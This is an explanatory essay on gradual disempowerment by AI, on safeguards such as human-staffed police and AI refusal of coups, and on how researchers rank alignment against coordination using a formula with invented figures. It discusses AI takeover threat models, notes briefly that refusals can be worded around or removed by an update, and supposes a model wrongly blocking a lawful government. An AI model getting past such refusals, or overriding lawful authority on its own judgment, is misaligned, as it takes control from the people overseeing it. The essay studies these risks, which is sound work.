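Human control of the police and armed forces keeps the government directly dependent on people. Officers can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues add that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits them from.

The protection against unlawful orders depends on how many people have to agree to carry them out. Suppose an order takes 100 officers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing and alerting a judge. The chance that at least one does so is more than 99 per cent. If five operators can carry out the same order with an automated force, the chance is only 23 per cent. The real difference would be smaller because officers influence one another, but a ruler can also handpick five loyal people much more easily than a hundred. A law that merely requires "human control" could therefore leave very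 little of the original protection.

A country that waits for human approval before it shoots down a missile may lose the war, so it is hard to keep requiring approval unless rivals agree to do the same. Police forces don't compete with foreign rivals, so a country can keep human officers without risking invasion. It could let machines defend its borders while banning their use against its own citizens, though a government that controlled the army's machines might ignore the ban.

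Of the political safeguards, this one has the best chance of working against a government that would rather rule without consent, because it makes the government depend on the consent of its officers. It has to come early, because a government that has already replaced its police has no reason to hire people who might disobey it.

### Officials who only sign

Lawmakers could require that humans make certain government decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or ending someone's benefits. But these officials, like the freight firms' managers, may simply sign whatever the AI recommends. An official who must approve 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to read the file.

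Sahoo proposes requiring people to deliberate on the most important decisions, even if AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't practise it. Protected budgets would keep long-term planners employed through each crisis. This would be slower and more expensive, and officials would sometimes make mistakes that AI would have avoided. A sensible law would accept these drawbacks for a few decisions that affect who holds power, but not for routine ones such as issuing parking permits.

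Drago and Laine want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards while the idea still sounds silly. It would also make sense to ban AI judges or ministers now, when few people would oppose it. In ten years, such a ban might require a government to dismiss systems it relies on. All these rules would keep trained people in place who could resist or take over, but the rules bind a government only as long as somebody can enforce them. A government that no longer fears its courts or voters can repeal the rules.

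### An adviser for every citizen

Citizens could have their own AI systems. Drago and Laine want these to be closely aligned with each user and preferably to run on equipment the user controls. Such a system could explain a proposed law, detect that a benefits office had broken its own rules, and find other people with the same complaint. This would help if, as Kulveit and colleagues foresee, laws drafted by AI become too complex for people to understand unaided.

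AI advisers strengthen people who already have some leverage. They make voters harder to fool, which matters when a minister needs votes. Otherwise, citizens will understand what is happening to them but be unable to stop it. Advisers could help them organise protests, but the government might use its own AI to predict the protests and break them up. A government or company that controls the equipment the advisers run on could also switch them off or change what they say.

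### AI systems that refuse

If soldiers and officials protect the public by refusing unlawful orders, the AI systems that replace them could do the same. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even one by Anthropic. A general planning a coup with such a system would risk its refusal, just as with human soldiers.

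This safeguard doesn't depend on the government needing its citizens, so it could work where votes and advisers fail. A well-trained model might refuse more reliably than a frightened soldier. But a plotter who finds wording that gets past one copy of a model can probably get past all of them, and a developer can remove the refusal from every copy with a single update. A government could also train its own model or buy a more obedient one. To prevent this, the law would have to require every AI system the state uses to refuse in the same way, and independent inspectors would have to test those systems repeatedly.

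A model may not recognise that it is helping with a coup, because planners can divide the work into ordinary tasks such as updating a duty roster or changing the passwords at a television station. After a disputed election, each side may sincerely accuse the other of seizing power. A model that chose the wrong side could block the lawful government, so whoever writes its refusal rules also gains political power.

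The largest gap in training models to resist coups is that gradual disempowerment may involve no seizure of power. A parliament can legally vote to automate the tax office one year and the police five years later, because each change saves money and most voters approve. The training would give a model no reason to refuse any of this work, even though, after the last vote, the model might be the only thing left in the security services that could still disobey.

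## Why do researchers rank the interventions differently?

Most people who argued over the Production Web in 2021 would have welcomed better alignment, sensible regulation and stronger institutions. They disagreed about where another researcher or another million dollars would do the most good. In economists' terms, they disagreed about *marginal value*, the good that one more unit of effort does given what others already do.

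Andrew Critch thought a new researcher as able as Paul Christiano would do more good by studying how many people and many AI systems affect one another than by working on alignment. He didn't want Christiano himself to stop working on alignment, or other alignment researchers to switch unless the change suited them. Christiano read Critch's 2021 post and the one before it as attempts to change what junior researchers work on, and he argued in public partly so that those researchers could judge for themselves.

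### A formula for one more unit of effort

The disagreement is easier to follow with a simple formula:

V = m × Σ(p × f)

Here p is the probability of a particular risk, and f is the share of that risk an intervention would remove if it succeeded. The sum (Σ) of p × f over all the risks is how much success would lower the probability of catastrophe. One more unit of effort raises the chance of success by m, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by V.

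The following example uses invented values, with a 10 per cent chance of takeover and a 10 per cent chance of an agentless catastrophe. A unit of effort might be a hundred people working for five years.

| Intervention | Share of takeover risk removed | Share of agentless risk removed | Σ(p × f) | m | V, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-user alignment | 80% | 40% | 12% | 0.2% | 240 |
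| Coordination and regulation | 30% | 60% | 9% | 0.2% | 180 |
| AI designed to cooperate | 10% | 30% | 4% | 0.25% | 100 |
| Keeping people powerful | 0% | 50% | 5% | 0.15% | 75 |

Successful alignment work removes 8 percentage points of takeover risk and 4 of agentless risk. One unit of effort raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, so it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 240 in a million.

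The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Alignment | Coordination | Cooperative AI | People powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **240** | 180 | 100 | 75 |
| Agentless risk is 20%, not 10% | **320** | 300 | 175 | 150 |
| Agentless risk is 30% | 400 | **420** | 250 | 225 |
| Takeover risk is 3%, not 10% | 128 | **138** | 83 | 75 |
| Alignment removes 90% of agentless risk, not 40% | **340** | 180 | 100 | 75 |
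| Alignment removes 5% of agentless risk | 170 | **180** | 100 | 75 |
| m for alignment is 0.1%, not 0.2% | 120 | **180** | 100 | 75 |
| m for keeping people powerful is 0.6%, not 0.15% | 240 | 180 | 100 | **300** |

The two risks affect the ranking only through their ratio. Someone who puts both at 1 per cent gets values ten times smaller than someone who puts both at 10 per cent, but in the same order. Doubling the agentless risk also leaves the order unchanged, so two people can disagree a good deal about the danger and still support the same work. With these values of f and m, coordination overtakes alignment once an agentless catastrophe is more than two and a half times as likely as a takeover.

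People who agree exactly on the risks can also choose different work. If both risks are 10 per cent, someone who expects alignment to remove 40 per cent of the agentless risk should put alignment first, and someone who expects it to remove 5 per cent should put coordination first.

The formula treats success as all or nothing, although a partial agreement may be worth having. It also assumes that the risks don't affect each other, and that assumption matters a lot when the risks are large.

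### How likely is each catastrophe?

In the 2021 debate, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10 per cent or more. In such a race, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control over their technology, and over the safety of what it does, until people died out against their will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Both estimates had fallen a good deal in about three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. He also asked Carl Shulman for a percentage, but Shulman gave arguments instead.

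By October 2024, Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI. He estimated about a 35 per cent chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first few AGI systems, with four fifths of that risk before 2030. He estimated a further 50 per cent chance, mostly between 2030 and 2040, that humanity would gradually surrender control and then die out through pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination.

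These are one man's judgments, and he presents them as forecasts he would like others to prove wrong. The two sets of figures also use different categories. In the 2024 figures, an early loss of control could involve several systems or companies, which his 3 per cent for a single power did not cover.

Even so, probabilities explain little by themselves. With the invented values of f and m above, coordination scores slightly higher than alignment under Critch's 2021 probabilities, by 138 to 128. Under his 2024 probabilities, alignment scores higher, by 960 to 810, because takeover makes up a larger part of the total. Yet in 2024 he was spending most of his time on a healthcare company meant to counter the gradual danger, so his reasons must lie mainly in other parts of the calculation.

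Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, rejected Critch's emphasis. Another reader had called the RAAP post one of the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, because it showed that catastrophe doesn't require an agent to take over the world. Kokotajlo thought the post was well written and that agentless problems were real, but that most of the danger came from agents and the post encouraged people to work on the wrong problems. In the formula, he gives takeover a much larger p than agentless risk.

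How fast AI improves affects this ratio. One commenter argued that slow progress makes a single rogue system much less dangerous, because people have time to notice it and respond. Slow progress helps less against many interacting systems, since people could have plenty of warning and still fail to coordinate. If so, agentless failures would make up most of the risk in a slow transition, even though the total risk would be lower. Two researchers might therefore rank interventions differently only because one expects AI to transform the economy in two years and the other in twenty.

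In June 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey on scenarios for an AI catastrophe. Surveys like theirs can show whether Critch's or Kokotajlo's view of the danger is unusual. But a survey of probabilities covers only p, so experts who gave identical answers could still have good reasons to work on different things.

### Would people let it happen?

The probability of gradual disempowerment depends heavily on whether people resist. In August 2026, Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a critique of two gradual scenarios. One is by Kulveit and colleagues. The other, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption building up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both scenarios, in which people are mostly passive, include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and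 none that slows the process down.

Jedlička gives several reasons to expect people to resist AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI. The people AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. He imagines society dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and a resistance of people who have lost work or independence to it.

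He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", and expects different countries to follow different paths. The European Union's labour protections and social insurance may soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party has the means to control how companies use AI. Early choices can also have lasting effects, as when Britain settled a dispute between railway companies with an 1846 law on track width.

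People may also react before the technology arrives. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it wasn't in trouble before. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting a technological one.

The general objection seems right, since resistance has shaped most technological change and a forecast should account for it. A commenter in the 2021 debate made a related point about nuclear weapons. The world has had many near misses but no nuclear war, which suggests a strong pressure against the worst outcome, though it could also be luck.

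But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolt and assume that a state with AI security forces could contain it. If they are right, resistance is a good reason for optimism only while security forces are human. Competition may also make countries on different paths converge again, as in version 1c of the Production Web.

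Jedlička gives no probabilities, and his argument could raise or lower them. Conflict makes quiet disempowerment less likely but could produce a war that is just as bad. His argument has a clearer effect on m. Paying for a protest that would have happened anyway adds nothing, but giving an angry public a workable bill to demand might add a lot.

### How much would alignment remove?

Shulman and Critch disagreed less about the probability of a disaster involving many companies than their exchange suggests. Shulman thought it quite possible that a "robot rebellion" would include software from more than one company or country. One firm might release a rogue system that outcompetes others because nobody has paid to make it safe, or a fault in one leading company's software might spread widely. But he counted such cases as alignment failures, so he could agree that the risk of a disaster with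 many actors was substantial and still expect reasonably good single-user alignment to remove most of the danger.

In the formula, Shulman gives alignment a high f for both risks. Critch gives it a low f for the gradual one because he expects some owners to give their obedient systems destructive instructions. In 2020 he had argued that alignment could do harm by bringing deployment forward and leaving less time for treaties, which would make f negative. If alignment research increased the agentless risk by 10 per cent instead of reducing it by 40, its value in the example would fall from 240 to 140, and coordination would rank first.

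Coordination may do more against takeover than the example assumes. In 2024, Critch thought the best hope of reducing early loss of control was regulation that allowed a wide range of AI applications but strictly banned fully automated AI research. If such a rule removed 70 per cent of the takeover risk instead of 30, coordination would be worth 260 and rank above alignment, even with the agentless risk unchanged.

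Rohin Shah, the newsletter writer who compared the Production Web with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, thought both stories required a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. If the two failures are independent, making the less likely one a percentage point less likely lowers the risk of catastrophe more than doing the same for the other. For example, if alignment fails with a probability of 20 per cent and coordination with a probability of 60 per cent, the risk is 12 per cent. Making alignment 1 percentage point less likely to fail lowers the risk by 0.6 points, but the same improvement in coordination lowers it by only 0.2.

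If a catastrophe requires failures of both alignment and coordination, pessimism about coordination is a reason to work on alignment. Optimism about alignment also makes coordination work less valuable, because good alignment would prevent the catastrophe anyway. Critch agreed with Shah about the stories, yet he expects companies to make a lot of progress on alignment and still recommends work on coordination. His position makes most sense if he is also worried about disasters that need no alignment failure, such as the replacement of humanity by people who don't mind it. It could also make sense if improving coordination takes much less work than improving alignment by the same amount.

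### What will others do anyway?

Critch's case for coordination rests largely on his belief that industry will pay for alignment because it wants AI systems that do what their owners ask. The Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, covers which safety problems he expects industry to solve by itself.

In his survey of research areas that year, Critch scored each area out of 10 for how much it helps prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He also scored how neglected it was and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

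| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making an AI system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Holding the makers and users of AI responsible | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Turning many people's wishes into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
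| Fairness | How AI systems treat different people | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage during a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to new situations | Reliability when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
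| Preference learning | Working out what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lowest-ranked areas are mostly ones that companies need for their products. A firm can't sell a system that fails whenever conditions change, so Critch expects it to pay for robustness. He expects companies to use preference learning mainly to model customers well enough to sell them things and show them ads they will click on.

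A research area can be neglected and still score low. Critch considered agent foundations the most neglected area but gave it only 3 for helpfulness, because people could also use the results to build something harmful, such as better tools for controlling public opinion. He gave interpretability 8, partly because it could make cooperation between organisations easier. But he expected firms to take it up, and said he might lose enthusiasm if all the work served commercial or military aims.

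Side effects remain neglected because companies have less incentive to prevent harm that no single agent causes. Critch observes that legal systems can more easily define and punish harm when somebody is responsible for it. A company therefore has a stronger incentive to prevent damage from its own product than damage from the interaction between its product and a competitor's.

The scores also show that the researchers disagreed less on some points than it seemed. Shulman and Christiano were sceptical of multi-agent reinforcement learning, and Critch had given the field 2 out of 10 for helpfulness only a few months before he recommended multi-agent research in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch and Christiano disagreed more clearly about social choice, which Critch scored 7 and Christiano wouldn't have put near the top of his list.

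Christiano thought Critch's view was that companies will try so hard to align their systems that extra researchers won't change much. Critch replied that his actual reason was that relations among the many people and companies with a stake in AI will shape what those companies want their systems to do, and that alignment research doesn't affect this. He said he would change his mind and send new researchers to alignment if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

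Christiano did not think effort was the issue, because the companies in Critch's own story try to align their systems and fail. A crowded field can still be a good place to work if its problem is decisive and unsolved. Suppose each doubling of researchers adds the same amount to the chance of success. If two problems are equally hard, one more person then adds ten times as much in a field of 100 as in a field of 1,000. But if each doubling helps ten times as much in the larger field, one more person helps equally in both. The number of researchers only measures how neglected a problem is, so we would also have to estimate how hard it is.

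Shah came to care less about the ranking. In 2021, he guessed that one more technical researcher would usually do more good in alignment, other things being equal. But he thought it mattered more which topic interested the researcher, and Critch strongly agreed. An enthusiastic researcher may accomplish several times as much as a bored one. In the example, someone whose effort had half the usual effect in alignment would do more good in coordination.

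### Could aligned AI do the rest?

Some researchers rank alignment first even though they expect it to leave other problems unsolved, because they expect aligned AI to solve those problems. In the formula, this belief raises alignment's f, since success would also provide a capable assistant. It also lowers m for work on cooperation today, because AI could later do the same work faster.

In the example, suppose aligned AI could work out enough agreements to raise the share of agentless risk that alignment removes from 40 to 70 per cent. Alignment would then be worth 300. If human research on cooperative AI also became a fifth as effective, its value would fall from 100 to 20. A researcher who accepts both assumptions would value alignment 15 times as highly as cooperative AI. One who doubts that AI can do this work would keep the original figures and value alignment only 2.4 times as highly,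 even if the two agreed about every danger.

One commenter took a position between solving cooperation now and trusting later AI to solve it. He wanted researchers to make AI systems philosophically competent. People could ask "safe" AI systems how to bargain and govern one another, he argued, but this would fail if the systems were bad at that kind of problem. He thought that bargaining is partly philosophical and that many other philosophical problems will arise during and after the transition to AI.

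Critch's objection that people couldn't judge the answers affects how much anyone should expect from such a plan. A technical result, such as a faster chip, is easy to test, but a proposal for combining the wishes of eight billion people is much harder to test, and a mistake in it might be impossible to reverse.

### Which problem comes first?

Critch expects early loss of control to threaten people sooner than gradual replacement does. That seems like a reason to work on early loss of control first, because a policy that would protect people in 2035 can't help anyone who dies in 2029.

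The argument for addressing the earlier danger first is stronger when the budget is limited. Money spent in 2032 can still reduce a danger that arrives in 2035, but it can't prevent a takeover in 2029. More people will also work on the later danger once it becomes obvious. Today's effort should therefore go to the earlier danger, unless the later one needs long preparation.

Critch began working on AI control in 2012. By about 2016, he came to believe that risks involving many actors would be even more neglected than control, because they are harder to turn into concrete research problems. By 2024, he considered loss of control much closer than when he started, but also much less neglected. He believes he anticipated technology fairly well over the previous decade, so he prefers to prepare for problems that may not become obvious for another five or ten years.

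His probabilities give another reason, which the simple formula misses. People who survive the early danger still have to survive the later one. According to his figures, 65 per cent of possible futures get past the early danger, and 50 of those 65 end in gradual extinction, so the chance of gradual extinction after surviving the early danger is about 77 per cent.

Completely removing only the early danger would raise survival from 15 per cent to 23, because most of the people saved would die later. Removing only the gradual danger would raise it to 65 per cent. Each kind of work becomes more valuable if the other succeeds, because removing both dangers would raise survival to 100 per cent, a gain of 85 points, while the two separate gains add up to 58.

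The way a formula combines risks can reverse a ranking. With Critch's 2024 probabilities, alignment is worth 960 and coordination 810 if the risks are added separately. If people must instead survive both dangers in turn, alignment is worth about 700 and coordination about 745. Alignment loses more because, in this invented example, most of its benefit comes from reducing the first danger.

The correction is small if both risks are small. If each is 10 per cent, nine in ten of the people saved from a takeover would also survive what came next. The correction therefore matters mainly to people as pessimistic as Critch, and it helps to explain how someone can believe that a takeover is likely and soon but still work mostly on something else.

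### Is it a catastrophe at all?

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in its profile of gradual disempowerment that it is "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are, and that it is unclear which interventions are best. It still considers the problem potentially very important and wants more people to study it. It mostly suggests research to understand the problem better, by people trained in subjects such as history, economics and philosophy as well as machine learning.

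The profile lists four reasons someone might think the problem isn't pressing. One is that advanced AI may help people solve it if they avoid the other risks. Another is that AI systems that aren't scheming against people may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. A third is that there may be no good solutions, in which case m is close to zero however large the danger. These are disagreements about the values of terms already in the formula.

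The last reason is that losing power might not be a catastrophe, or might lead to a future nearly as good as the alternatives. 80,000 Hours mentions versions that could look like utopia, in which benevolent AI systems manage society and people flourish. It also mentions that humanity might one day willingly leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. But it describes much worse versions too, in which AI systems without conscious experience replace people, or digital agents compete ruthlessly and leave little of value.

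The formula counts every catastrophe as equally bad, but we can multiply each risk by a weight for how bad the outcome would be. If the typical agentless outcome were half as bad as a takeover, the value of alignment in the example would fall from 240 to 200 and the value of coordination from 180 to 120. The value of keeping people powerful would fall by half, to about 38. That value would be zero for someone who saw nothing bad in a comfortable life without power and expected nothing worse.

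How much weight to give human power depends on why people should have it, which no forecast of what AI will do can settle. Someone who values power only for the safety and comfort it secures could hand it to a sufficiently reliable guardian, but someone who thinks people should decide their own future would count that as a loss even if the guardian never failed.
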